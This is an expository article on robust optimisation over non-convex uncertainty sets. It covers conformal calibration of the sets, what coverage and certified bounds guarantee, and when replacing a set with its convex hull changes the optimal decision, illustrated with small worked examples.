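# Robust decisions over non-convex uncertainty sets: solution methods and what they guarantee

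## The decision problem and which uncertainty sets are non-convex

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions that must be made before all the relevant numbers are known. A planner does not need probabilities for the unknown numbers. She chooses the set of values she wants protection against and picks the decision whose worst outcome over that set is least bad. The idea goes back to a 1973 note by A. L. Soyster. It became a field in the 1990s, and *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) set out the general scheme.

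Write x for the decision, u for the uncertain parameter (one number or a list of them) and f(x,u) for the cost of decision x when the parameter turns out to be u. The uncertainty set U holds the values of u against which the decision must stand. The robust, or min-max, problem is:

minimise φ(x) over the allowed decisions x, where φ(x) = max of f(x,u) over u in U.

This is one problem nested in another. The inner problem is to find the u in U with the highest cost for a fixed x. The outer problem is to find the x with the lowest worst-case cost φ(x). *Robust Optimization*, a set of lecture slides (Diehl, 2026), presents this as a game in which the planner moves first and then an adversary called nature picks u. Because nature moves second, its best reply can change with x, so planning against one fixed "bad scenario" is usually not enough.

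Many papers put u in the constraints instead of the cost. The two forms are equivalent, because minimising φ(x) is the same as minimising a number s subject to f(x,u) ≤ s for every u in U. If U is infinite, there are infinitely many constraints.

### Why anyone would plan for the worst case

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give several reasons why data can be uncertain. Some data, like demand, prices or the loads on a bridge, lie in the future, while others, like the stiffness of a material, exist already but cannot be measured exactly. Sometimes the data are exact but the decision is carried out inexactly, as when a factory aims for a bar of a given size and produces one that is 5% off. In engineering, a violated constraint can mean an explosion or a collapse, so keeping the average violation small is not enough.

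Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's best-known illustration is a cantilever arm, a frame of thin elastic bars. The designer distributes a fixed volume of material to make the frame as stiff as possible under one expected load. Compliance is the energy stored under a load, so lower compliance means a stiffer frame. If that design's compliance under the expected load is scaled to 1, a force one-tenth as large acting elsewhere on the frame raises it above 3,000. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then solved the robust version, which also protects against every small load of that size. The new arm has compliance 1.0024 under the expected load and at most 1.003 under the small ones.

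The loss from using a robust solution will not always be that small. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski concede that the approach can look too conservative where occasional violations are tolerable, though they think it worth trying even there. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, also make a computational argument for it, using a portfolio of ten risky assets and 300 months of past returns. Minimising the exact probability of a loss took about 5.2 hours for eight instances, while 600 robust versions took under ten minutes in total. On the original data, the exact model lowered the loss probability by at most around 2–3% compared with the better robust portfolios. When they randomly perturbed the returns by up to 2%, some robust portfolio beat the exact one every time. They report only a single random trial, but they call it typical.

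### Convex sets and convex functions

A set is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points lies entirely within the set (Davenport and Romberg, 2026). In symbols, if u and v are in the set, then so is (1−θ)u + θv for every θ between 0 and 1. A filled disc and a solid brick are convex, but a banana and a pair of islands are not.

A function is convex, like a bowl, if the line segment between any two points on its graph always lies on or above the graph. It is concave, like a dome, if the segment always lies on or below the graph. For example, x² is convex, −u² is concave, and a linear function is both.

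The two standard uncertainty sets are both convex. The first is the ellipsoid,

U = {u : (u − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − c) ≤ γ²},

where c is the centre, the matrix Σ (often a covariance matrix estimated from data) fixes the tilt and proportions, and γ fixes the size. Houska, in *Convex Robust Optimization*, writes it in an equivalent way: every point of the ellipsoid is c + γΣ^(1/2)v for some v in the unit ball. An ellipsoid is therefore a ball that someone has stretched, rotated and shifted. These operations turn straight segments into straight segments, and a ball is convex, so the ellipsoid is too.

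The second is the box,

U = {u : ℓᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ hᵢ for every coordinate i}.

The simplest method sets ℓᵢ and hᵢ to the smallest and largest values in the sample, as *Robust Optimal Network Reduction for Distribution Systems* (2026) does for power injections in an electricity grid. A box is convex because any point between two of its members has each coordinate between theirs.

### How a set stops being convex

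The cantilever example began with a non-convex set of loads, made up of a ball of small forces with radius 0.1 and the single expected load at distance 1 from the ball's centre, with nothing in between. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski enclosed both in the smallest ellipsoid centred at the origin and solved the problem over that ellipsoid. The solution still protects against every original load, but the ellipsoid also adds loads outside the original set, and a planner may have to accept a worse solution to protect against those.

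One way to avoid paying is to keep the pieces separate. Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky (2025), in *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets*, write such a union set as

U = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U_K,

where each piece is a box, an ellipsoid or a polytope (a shape with flat faces). The attraction is a tight fit to irregular data. If past observations form two clusters, a single ellipsoid has to cover the empty ground between them. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023), in *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, complain of exactly this, that boxes and ellipsoids are "necessarily convex and often overly conservative", and use a union of balls instead, each centred on one prediction from a generative model. Unions can happen to be convex (two boxes side by side may make a larger box), but usually they are not.

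A hole also makes a set non-convex. In a ring, the straight line between opposite points crosses the empty middle. The one-dimensional counterpart is an interval with a gap.

The third way is to apply a nonlinear map g, typically a neural network, to a ball, instead of the stretching and shifting that produce an ellipsoid. The set is then U = {g(z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Brenner, Khorramfar et al., 2024) builds U from the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn simple random noise into realistic data. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (Wedemeyer, Cramer et al., 2026) uses a normalizing flow, whose map is also invertible, to turn a disc into a crescent that fits crescent-shaped data. But a smooth invertible map cannot turn a disc into a ring, so the flow trained on ring-shaped data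 produced a C-shaped set, which contained 79% of the distribution.

A network can also take u as input and be used to test whether u belongs to the uncertainty set. Goerigk and Kurtz (2020), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, define U as all u whose network output lies within a distance R of a fixed centre. They prove that U is a finite union of convex pieces if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

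Finally, any finite list of two or more separate points is non-convex, but the inner problem is easy because one can compute the cost at each point and take the largest. The outer problem may still be hard. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a result of Kouvelis and Yu that finding a route that minimizes the longer of its two lengths under two cost scenarios is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large instances efficiently. This problem is hard because routes are discrete. With continuous decisions and a cost convex in x, a short list of scenarios is easy to handle.

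### Two small examples

In Example 1, a buyer buys a fraction t of one unit from one supplier and the remaining 1−t from another, so x = (t, 1−t) with t in [0,1]. The unit prices are u = (u₁, u₂) and the cost is u·x = tu₁ + (1−t)u₂. One supplier will be expensive and the other cheap, but the buyer does not know which. The uncertainty set U consists of two discs of radius 1, centred at (4,1) and (1,4). The midpoint of the centres, (2.5, 2.5), is about 2.12 from each, so it lies outside both discs and U is not convex.

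In Example 2, the decision maker chooses a real number x, and a single number u is uncertain. The cost is f(x,u) = x² + xu − u², and U = [−2,−1] ∪ [1,2]. The decision maker knows the size of u to within a factor of two but not its sign. U is not convex because 0 lies between the two intervals but outside U.

In Example 1 the cost is linear in u. Goerigk and Kurtz point out that for such costs, replacing U with its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it) does not change the worst-case cost. In Example 2 the cost is curved in u, so this justification does not apply.

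### What convexity is good for

If f is convex in x for each u, then φ is convex in x for any choice of U, because the pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex. Houska stresses that this holds however f depends on u. Both examples meet the condition, so in both, every local minimum of the outer problem is global. The difficulty caused by a non-convex U lies in the inner problem.

If U is convex and f is concave in u, a combination that Houska calls lower-level convexity, then every local maximum of the inner problem is a global maximum. Suppose a search stops at a point u′ where no small step raises the cost, although some u* in U has a higher cost. The segment from u′ to u* stays inside U because U is convex. Because f is concave, the cost along the segment is at least the linear interpolation between the costs at its ends, which increases from u′ to u*. A small step toward u* would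 therefore raise the cost, contradicting the assumption that no small step does.

The argument fails in Example 2. With x = 1, the cost is 1 + u − u². A search that starts at u = −1.5 and moves uphill stops at u = −1, where the cost is −1, because going further would leave U. The true worst case is at u = 1, where the cost is 1. The cost function is concave, but the gap in U keeps the search from reaching this point.

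The other benefit is a dual, a minimisation problem whose answer equals the inner maximum. Describe U as the points where some function h(u) ≤ 0, pick a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and let

D(x,λ) = max over all u, inside U or not, of f(x,u) − λh(u).

For u in U the term −λh(u) is zero or positive, so D(x,λ) is an upper bound on φ(x) for every λ. Under lower-level convexity, with h convex and at least one point where h(u) < 0, the smallest of these bounds equals φ(x). The planner can then minimise over x and λ together, which turns the min-max problem into a plain minimisation. Bertsimas and colleagues do this for linear costs, where the robust version of a linear program is a larger linear program if U has flat faces. Without convexity, each D(x,λ) is still an upper bound, but even the smallest may be strictly above φ(x).

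A convex U alone does not guarantee any of this. Houska gives an example where U is a single ellipse, but the cost contains the square of an uncertain term and so curves upwards in u. At the optimal decision, the inner problem has two separate local peaks.

### Four things called a guarantee

Authors in this literature use the word "guarantee" for largely unrelated claims. One is coverage, which means that the true parameter lies in U with at least a stated probability, say 95%. Coverage depends on how the modeller calibrates U on data, not on the decision or the algorithm. If it holds, the true cost of any decision x, fixed once U is known, is at most φ(x) with at least the same probability.

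That helps only if someone knows φ(x), or a number above it. A certified upper bound is a number B with a proof that B ≥ φ(x). Diehl notes that checking a sample of points from U errs in the wrong direction, since the largest cost in the sample can only be equal to or lower than the true maximum. The uphill search in Example 2 would report −1 when φ(1) is 1. What the planner wants is the chain

true cost ≤ φ(x) ≤ B,

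in which coverage supplies the first inequality and the certificate the second. Brenner and colleagues calibrate their set for coverage but look for its worst case by gradient ascent, which is a heuristic. The first link is in place and the second is missing.

A decision x is optimal if no other allowed decision has a lower φ(x), and optimal to within a stated ε if none is lower by more than ε. A decision can have a valid certificate and still be far from optimal. It can also be exactly optimal for a set U that does not contain the true value half the time.

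Convergence, the weakest of the four claims, means only that the algorithm's steps settle down, possibly at the wrong point, as the search in Example 2 does. Patel and colleagues distinguish these claims more clearly than most. In one lemma, they assume coverage and derive an upper bound that holds with the same probability. In another, they prove that their iterations come within any chosen ε of the lowest worst-case cost, provided that f is convex in x and concave in u and that the maximum over each ball is computed exactly.

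Even an exact method can give wrong answers if its solver makes errors. Wedemeyer and colleagues solved their subproblems with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can prove global optimality, and found that in some early runs it reported suboptimal solutions as optimal. The errors stopped when they raised a setting that makes the solver check its arithmetic more carefully.

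## Building the set from data and what coverage promises

In the chain true cost ≤ φ(x) ≤ B, the first inequality depends on coverage, which has to come from data. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which turns any forecasting model's predictions into sets that contain the true value with a chosen probability. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) brought it to robust optimisation. The older way to size an ellipsoid was to look up γ in a chi-squared table, which gives the right coverage only for normally distributed data and large samples, whereas conformal prediction requires neither normality nor a large sample.

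The coverage guarantee does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but prices that drift upward for years do not.

A planner usually has some information before she decides, such as a weather forecast or the day of the week. This information is the context w. Each past case is then a pair (w,u), and the set U can vary with w.

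### Calibration step by step

The common version, split conformal calibration, has five steps.

1. Divide the past cases into two parts and train a forecasting model on one of them.
2. Choose a score s(w,u), a number that grows as u fits the forecast for w less well. The distance between u and the forecast is the simplest choice.
3. Compute the scores of the n held-out cases and sort them.
4. For a target coverage of 1−α, compute k = (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
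5. For a new context w, let U be the set of all u with s(w,u) ≤ q.

Suppose the planner holds out 99 cases and wants 95% coverage. Then k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest score sets the size of U. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new case's score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The true u falls outside U only if that rank is 96 or higher, which has probability 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

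The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the forecast, so a bad model gives a valid but very large set. Patel and colleagues mention the extreme case of a score that equals 1 for every u, where the set contains all possible values and is useless despite its perfect coverage. Having too few held-out cases has the same effect. With fewer than 19, k is larger than n at the 95% level, so no finite q guarantees coverage.

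Johnstone and Cox also describe a "full" version that holds out no data. It takes a lot of computation because it refits the model for every candidate value of u. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, avoid the full version partly because it can produce non-convex sets.

### The score fixes the shape

Calibration sets only the number q. The score determines the shape of U, and the planner can use any score that she fixes before calibrating. In the table, û is the forecast for the context w, and hⱼ is the typical size of the forecast error in coordinate j.

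| Score | Resulting set U | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any coordinate, after dividing each error by its hⱼ | Box around û with half-widths q·hⱼ | Yes |
| √((u − û)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − û)) | Ellipsoid around û with γ = q | Yes |
| Sum of the coordinate errors, after dividing each by its hⱼ | Budget set, a diamond in which all coordinates share one allowance for error | Yes |
| Distance from u to the nearest of K generated samples | Union of K balls of radius q | Usually not |

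*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) uses boxes, ellipsoids and budget sets. Each set contains the points u whose score stays below a threshold, and the sets are convex because the scores are convex functions of u. Patel and colleagues use the nearest-sample score, which is a minimum of several distances. A minimum of convex functions is generally not convex, so the resulting sets need not be convex.

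Example 1 could have come from such a score. Suppose a generative model returns the K = 2 samples (4,1) and (1,4), and the 95th smallest score is 1. Then U is the union of the two discs of radius 1 centred at these samples. A single disc centred at (2.5, 2.5) would need a radius of 3.12 to contain both, giving it almost five times their combined area.

A larger K usually reduces the total volume up to a point, but the computation needed to find the worst case grows in proportion to K. Patel and colleagues increase K until the estimated volume stops falling. They estimate the volume by drawing random points in each ball and counting only those closer to that ball's centre than to any other, so that overlaps count once.

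### From the set to the decision

Suppose the planner fixes x before u is known, and a number B satisfies f(x,u) ≤ B for every u in U. Then the probability that the true cost is at most B is at least the probability that U contains the true u.

Whenever the true u lies in U, the bound applies to it, so the true cost is at most B. The probability that the true cost is at most B is therefore at least the probability that the true u lies in U.

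Zhao and colleagues prove this for several bounds at once. If a decision respects a cost limit and ten constraints for every u in U, all eleven hold together with probability 95%, and the planner does not have to divide the 5% chance of failure among them. The proof needs only that the bounds hold for every u in U. It does not assume convexity or that x is optimal.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a version in which the manager sets an acceptable cost τ instead of a coverage level. The chosen decision is the one with the smallest k such that f(x,u) ≤ τ + k·s(w,u) for every possible u, including those outside U. Since the score is at most q on U, the cost is at most τ + kq with probability 95%. This is the bound D(x,λ) from the previous section, with h = s − q and λ = k, so it does not need a convex U. Zhao and colleagues also prove that targets and coverage levels lead to matching decisions,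 but that theorem relies on duality, and their conditions for it include a convex score and a cost that is concave in u.

The cost of protection is the gap between the best worst-case cost, min φ(x), and the lowest cost the planner could have achieved had she known u. Patel and colleagues bound this gap by assuming that f is L-Lipschitz in u, meaning that moving u by a distance d changes the cost of any decision by at most L·d. The gap then lies between 0 and L times the diameter of U, the largest distance between two of its points. This bound holds with at least the probability that U covers u.

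Suppose the true u is in U. Then φ(x) ≥ f(x,u) for every x, so the gap cannot be negative. Let x° be the best decision for the true u. Every point of U is within diam(U) of u, so φ(x°) ≤ f(x°,u) + L·diam(U). The best robust decision does at least as well as x° in the worst case, so the gap is at most L·diam(U).

In Example 1, L is 1 and the diameter is 6.24. The best robust decision is to buy half from each supplier, with a worst-case cost of 2.5 + 0.71 = 3.21. With hindsight, the buyer would buy everything from the cheaper supplier, whose price is between 0 and 2. The gap between the worst-case cost and the hindsight cost is therefore between 1.21 and 3.21, well inside the bound.

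The bound depends on the diameter of U, not its volume, and a set has the same diameter as its convex hull. Removing empty regions from U therefore tightens the bound only if it also reduces the diameter, although Patel and colleagues read the bound as a reason to prefer smaller sets. Zhao and colleagues sharpen the bound for convex problems with uncertain constraints by measuring the sensitivity of cost and constraints only at the decision that is best in hindsight. Their result assumes that U is a ball, in some metric, around a single forecast, which excludes a typical union.

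A decision can also be safe when U does not contain the true u. If a buyer's cost rises with a price and U is an interval of prices, a price below the interval does her no harm. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates a set of decisions instead of a set of u. The method starts with a family of decision sets that shrinks as a caution setting increases. For each held-out case, it finds the lowest setting at which every remaining decision would have met the constraint, then takes the conformal quantile of these settings. When the decision sets come from ordinary conformal sets, the lowest safe setting never exceeds the ordinary score, because at that score U already contains the true u and every decision that u would make infeasible has been removed. The planner then has at least as many decisions to choose from, and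 with probability 95% all of them are feasible, but U is no longer guaranteed to contain u with that probability.

### What 95% coverage leaves out

The 95% is an average over both new cases and calibration samples, but a planner has only one calibration sample. If the cases are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, the real coverage of a set built from 99 cases varies with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About one sample in forty gives a set that covers less than 90% of new cases. The standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases.

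The coverage guarantee is also an average over contexts, called marginal coverage. Suppose 90% of days are calm and 10% are stormy. A set that contains the true u on every calm day and on half the stormy ones has 95% marginal coverage. A planner who needs protection from storms wants conditional coverage, which is 95% for each value of w. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Foygel Barber and others that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. With smooth, low-dimensional contexts, giving more weight to calibration cases whose contexts resemble the new one achieves conditional coverage in the limit of large samples. Convergence becomes very slow as the number of context variables grows, so Zhao and colleagues keep marginal coverage as their main guarantee.

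A shift in the distribution breaks exchangeability. Yeh and colleagues tested this with electricity prices by training on the first 80% of days and evaluating on the last 20%. Coverage fell below the target, and further for ellipsoids and flexible learned sets than for boxes. They suspect that the more flexible sets had fitted the old distribution too closely. A union of many small balls could have the same problem.

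The guarantee also fails if the planner uses the calibration cases to choose the score. The rank argument depends on treating all 100 scores alike, but a score tuned on 99 of the cases tends to be lower on those than on the new one, so q comes out too small. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, bound the loss of coverage by how much the distribution of scores changes when the new case is swapped with an old one. Calibrating on fresh data restores the full guarantee, because the score is then fixed before calibration begins. In their experiments, the loss of coverage from reusing data was small. On a building-energy dataset with a 90% target, average coverage was 89.4% with reuse and 90.0% with fresh calibration data. Reuse caused no shortfall in three synthetic tasks with two uncertain numbers, though coverage did drop below the target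 in a test with four.

Patel and colleagues estimate volumes on separate data when they choose K, but this precaution is not quite enough. The radii in those estimates come from the calibration cases, so the choice of K still depends on the calibration data, and the algorithm then keeps the radius that goes with the chosen K. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by dividing the held-out data into three parts. They compute provisional sizes on one part and use another to pick the score with the lowest average worst-case cost. Then they discard the provisional sizes and calibrate the chosen score on the remaining part.

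Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each job. *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chooses among a list of models without splitting. Its faster method, E-CROMS, loses some coverage, but the loss vanishes as the data grow. F-CROMS builds the choice of model into the set and keeps the guarantee at every sample size.

### Convex or not?

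Patel and colleagues use non-convex sets for their tighter fit. They choose the nearest-sample score because the resulting set is a union of balls, which lets them solve the inner problem one ball at a time.

Others keep U convex and look for better convex shapes. Zhao and colleagues write that score design "should prioritize downstream tractability". Yeh and colleagues use an input-convex neural network, with weights constrained so that its output is convex in u. The set where this output is below q is convex, and it can approximate any bounded convex shape. If the cost is linear in u, the inner problem over this set is a linear program. Combining its dual with the outer problem gives a single convex minimisation.

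Because that minimisation has a well-behaved derivative, Yeh and colleagues can train the set on the cost of the decisions it leads to. Half of each training batch sets q. The method makes robust decisions for the other half and adjusts the network to lower their realised cost. A final calibration on held-out data gives the usual coverage. They leave non-convex sets to future work, since these derivatives would not be available.

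Their main experiment schedules a battery over 24 hours under uncertain electricity prices. The loss combines trading profit with penalties for rapid charging and for deviating from half charge. Over ten runs at each of four coverage levels from 80% to 99%, sets trained on decision loss outperformed every set trained only to predict prices. The learned convex set improved on the best prediction-trained box by up to 42% and on the best prediction-trained ellipsoid by up to 209%. Percentages above 100 are possible because profit counts as negative loss. Coverage stayed near the target when training and test days came from the same random split. The comparison did not include a union of balls.

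Zhao and colleagues tested simpler shapes on a simulated problem of spending a budget on items of uncertain value. Decisions based on their three conformal sets earned between 1,291 and 1,311 on average, compared with 1,311 for a plain point forecast, so protection lowered the average by less than 2% and did not raise it. An ellipsoid that ignored context was so large that the robust decision was to buy nothing.

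In their second study, the planner fixes seven days of orders for an online grocer. They calibrated on about 6,500 demand histories and tested on 500 others. At 90% coverage, their best set cut costs by 7.7% compared with the point forecast and by 27% compared with the context-free ellipsoid. The budget set had the lowest cost of the conformal shapes at every coverage level. However, they multiplied each test demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4, which raises demand by 10% on average and helps any policy that orders extra.

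Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Their own set is a polytope, with faces chosen to minimise the average worst-case cost on one batch of data and size calibrated on another. The other sets included boxes, the learned convex set of Yeh and colleagues, and a union of 1,000 balls. The table gives averages for a synthetic task with a linear cost (20 runs) and for the building-energy data (80 random splits), all with 90% target coverage. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight.

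| Set | Area, synthetic | Worst-case cost, synthetic | Regret, synthetic | Area, energy | Worst-case cost, energy | Regret, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.13 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Union of balls | 0.60 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Learned convex set (Yeh and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.146 | 0.034 | 0.74 | 0.360 | 0.044 |
| Learned polytope (Chen and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

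The union of balls had the smallest area in both tasks, but the learned polytope had the lowest worst-case cost. On the energy data, the polytope's area was more than twice the union's. On the synthetic data, the difference in worst-case cost between the two was small compared with the spread across runs, and they practically tied on two other synthetic cost functions. The union took about a second to build, while the polytope took roughly 27 minutes, most of it spent attempting to find an exact solution.

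The plain box had the highest worst-case cost in the table but the lowest regret in both tasks. In these tests, a set that allowed a better guarantee did not lead to decisions with lower realized cost.

The tests also could not show a benefit from the union of balls being non-convex, because all the costs were linear or otherwise convex in u. With such costs, a set's convex hull has the same worst case as the set and at least as much coverage, so the best convex set with 95% coverage is always at least as good as the best non-convex one. This applies to the battery problem too, since its loss is linear in prices. It does not apply to Example 2, where the cost at x = 0 is −u². That cost is highest at u = 0, in the middle of the gap, so filling the gap makes the worst case worse.

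## Checking whether the non-convexity changes the answer

In the cantilever example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski enclosed a non-convex U in an ellipsoid, which kept the design safe but could make it more cautious than necessary. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains U. The worst-case cost over the hull, φ̄(x), is at least φ(x) for every decision x, so any certified upper bound on φ̄(x) is also an upper bound on φ(x). Whether using the hull adds needless caution depends on the curvature of the cost in u.

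### The hull theorem

If f(x,u) is convex in u for every x, then φ̄(x) = φ(x) for every x.

To prove it, take any point v of the hull. It is a weighted average of finitely many points of U, v = θ₁u₁ + … + θₘuₘ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Convexity gives

f(x,v) ≤ θ₁f(x,u₁) + … + θₘf(x,uₘ).

Every cost on the right is at most φ(x), so their weighted average is too. The cost at any point of the hull is therefore at most φ(x). The outer problems over U and over the hull minimise the same function, so they have the same best decisions and the same value.

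It is enough that, for every x and every number c, the set of u with f(x,u) ≤ c is convex, a weaker condition than convexity of f in u. For c = φ(x), this set contains U and therefore also its convex hull. A ratio of two linear functions of u with a positive denominator, such as cost per unit delivered, meets this condition although it is generally not convex.

Linear costs are convex, so the theorem covers the case Goerigk and Kurtz point out. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) contains a stronger result for linear programs with a known objective and uncertain constraints. Each constraint must hold for every value its own data can take, so links between the data of different constraints have no effect. Suppose the two prices in Example 1 appeared in separate budget constraints, u₁x₁ ≤ b₁ and u₂x₂ ≤ b₂. The planner could then replace the two discs with the square [0,5] ×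 [0,5] without changing the feasible decisions, even though the square contains the point (5,5), where both suppliers are expensive.

In Example 1, the convex hull of the two discs has 85% more area than the discs, but the buyer's best decision is still to split the order evenly, with a worst case of 3.21. Other convex sets that contain U don't guarantee the same answer. For example, the single disc of radius 3.12 that covers both discs raises the worst case of the even split to 4.71.

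Even when replacing U with its convex hull does not change the answer, the hull can be hard to compute. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, compare linear problems in which U is a polyhedron (a flat-faced set) with problems in which U contains only the polyhedron's integer points. With one stage and continuous decisions, the first kind can be solved in polynomial time, but the second is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large instances efficiently. The hull of the integer points is also a polyhedron, but it can have a huge number of faces, and the planner does not start with a list of them. Using the original polyhedron instead can overstate the worst-case cost. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are non-negative and add up to at most 1.5, a cost of u₁ can reach 1.5 over the polyhedron but only 1 at its integer points.

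Replacing U with its convex hull helps mainly when the cost is linear in u and the hull has a short description, because the planner can then use the dual of the inner problem. When the cost is convex in u, the hull brings little benefit, because the inner problem can stay hard even when U is convex, as in Houska's ellipse example.

### Regret and two-stage problems

Some costs that look complicated are convex in u. Regret is one of them. The regret of x at u is

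r(x,u) = f(x,u) − min over all allowed decisions y of f(y,u).

If f is linear in u, regret is a linear function minus a minimum of linear functions. That minimum is concave, so regret is convex in u, and replacing the uncertainty set with its convex hull does not change the worst-case regret. The argument also works for discrete decisions. In Example 1, the regret of an even split is |u₁ − u₂|/2, and its maximum is 2.21 over both the discs and their hull. If f is convex but not linear in u, the subtracted minimum need not be concave, and the argument fails.

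In a two-stage problem, the planner chooses x, learns u, and then chooses a recourse decision y, such as overtime or an emergency order. A common linear form of the second-stage cost is

Q(x,u) = min over y ≥ 0 of d·y, subject to Wy ≥ h(u) − T(u)x,

where h and T depend linearly on u. The recourse costs d and the recourse matrix W are known. Because x is already fixed when u becomes known, the whole uncertain part sits on the right-hand side of the constraints.

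Q is then convex in u. Suppose y₁ is the optimal recourse for u₁ and y₂ is the optimal recourse for u₂. At the midpoint of u₁ and u₂, the midpoint of y₁ and y₂ satisfies the constraints and its cost is the average of the two costs. The optimal cost there is therefore at most this average, and the same argument works for any other weights. In *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*, Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues use linear programming duality to rewrite a similar two-stage problem as a maximum over multipliers. The expression is linear in u for each fixed multiplier, which is another way to see that Q is convex.

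*K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (Subramanyam, Gounaris and Wiesemann, 2017) gives a project scheduling example of this form. The project has m consecutive stages. Stage l has two parallel tasks that take times u_l and 1 − u_l, and the manager sets the start times after learning u. A stage lasts as long as its longer task, which takes ½ + |u_l − ½|. The uncertainty set contains all u for which the deviations |u_l − ½| add up to at most ½, so the project takes at most (m+1)/2. If the manager had to fix the start times in advance, the worst case would be m. The uncertainty set is a diamond with 2m corners, and replacing it with the corners alone leaves the worst case at (m+1)/2.

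Goerigk and Kurtz write that the convex hull can't replace U in multi-stage problems. This is right as a general warning but too broad for linear problems with continuous recourse and known d and W. In the two-stage problems of Poss and colleagues, u also appears only outside d and W. With continuous decisions in both stages, these problems are coNP-complete whether U is a polyhedron or only the integer points in it. The difficulty comes from the second stage, so making U convex does not remove it.

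### Where the hull changes the answer

The averaging argument fails if the recourse costs are uncertain. Suppose the buyer in Example 1 can wait until she knows both prices. She then buys from the cheaper supplier and pays min(u₁,u₂), which is concave in u. At every point in either disc, one of the prices is at most 2, so her worst-case cost is 2. The hull also contains points where neither supplier is cheap, such as (3.21, 3.21), which raises her worst-case cost to 3.21.

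The same thing happens if a planner prepares several solutions in advance and picks the best one once the costs are known. *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty* (2019) studies this case when at most a given number of costs jump from a low value to a high one. Allowing costs to rise part of the way makes a difference here, though not in the ordinary one-stage problem. The discrete version is NP-hard for shortest paths, spanning trees and assignments, although the one-stage problem is not. *Two-Stage Robust Optimization Problems with Two-Stage Uncertainty* (2021) similarly shows that many two-stage problems become NP-hard when costs can only jump. Replacing the set with its convex hull in such cases makes the problem easier but gives a more pessimistic answer.

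An uncertain recourse matrix can also invalidate the argument. Suppose a factory has two machines, and one of them will fail. After learning which one, the manager must use the other to produce one unit, which takes one machine-hour. Let u be the pair of machine speeds, so U contains only (1,0) and (0,1). The convex hull also contains (½,½), where both machines run at half speed and the unit takes two machine-hours. Replacing U with its hull therefore doubles the worst case from one machine-hour to two.

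With integer recourse, replacing the uncertainty set with its convex hull can change the worst case even if u enters only the right-hand side. Suppose a shop reorders in whole crates after learning its demand, and pays 1 for each crate's worth of surplus or shortage. If the demand is either 0 or 1 crate, the shop can always match it, so the worst case is 0. The hull also contains a demand of half a crate, which costs at least ½ whatever the shop orders. The averaging argument fails because the average of two whole-number orders may not be a whole number. Poss and colleagues find that two-stage problems with integer recourse are hard for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes whose first level consists of NP and coNP.

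In bilevel problems, a leader decides first, without fully knowing the objective that a follower will then optimise. *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem* (2024) notes that the leader generally can't replace U with its hull. The follower's choice can switch abruptly as u changes, so the leader's cost need not be convex in u. However, the paper proves that this replacement doesn't change the answer in a selection problem where each of the follower's item values comes from its own finite list, independently of the others. In that case, only the smallest and largest values on each list matter.

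### Solving Example 2

Example 2 has one stage, and the trouble comes from a cost that is concave in u. For a given x, the cost x² + xu − u² is highest at u = x/2 if nothing restricts u. Over the hull [−2,2] the adversary can use this point whenever |x| ≤ 4, so

φ̄(x) = x² + x²/4 = 1.25x².

The minimum is 0, at x = 0. Over the true set, u must have size at least 1. For |x| ≤ 2 the adversary does best with size exactly 1 and the same sign as x, which gives

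φ(x) = x² + |x| − 1.

The minimum is −1, again at x = 0. For |x| > 2, φ(x) is at least 5, so no decision in this range does better. The hull gives the right decision here but overstates its worst-case cost by 1.

The hull gives the right decision only because the problem is symmetric. If (x−1)² replaces x² in the cost, the formulas become (x−1)² + x²/4 for the hull and (x−1)² + |x| − 1 for the true set. The best decision is then 0.8 for the hull and 0.5 for the true set.

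| Decision | Worst case over the hull | Worst case over U |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.8 (best for the hull) | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| x = 0.5 (best for U) | 0.31 | −0.25 |

A planner who trusts the hull would therefore expect a worst case of 0.20 and actually face −0.16. She could have had −0.25.

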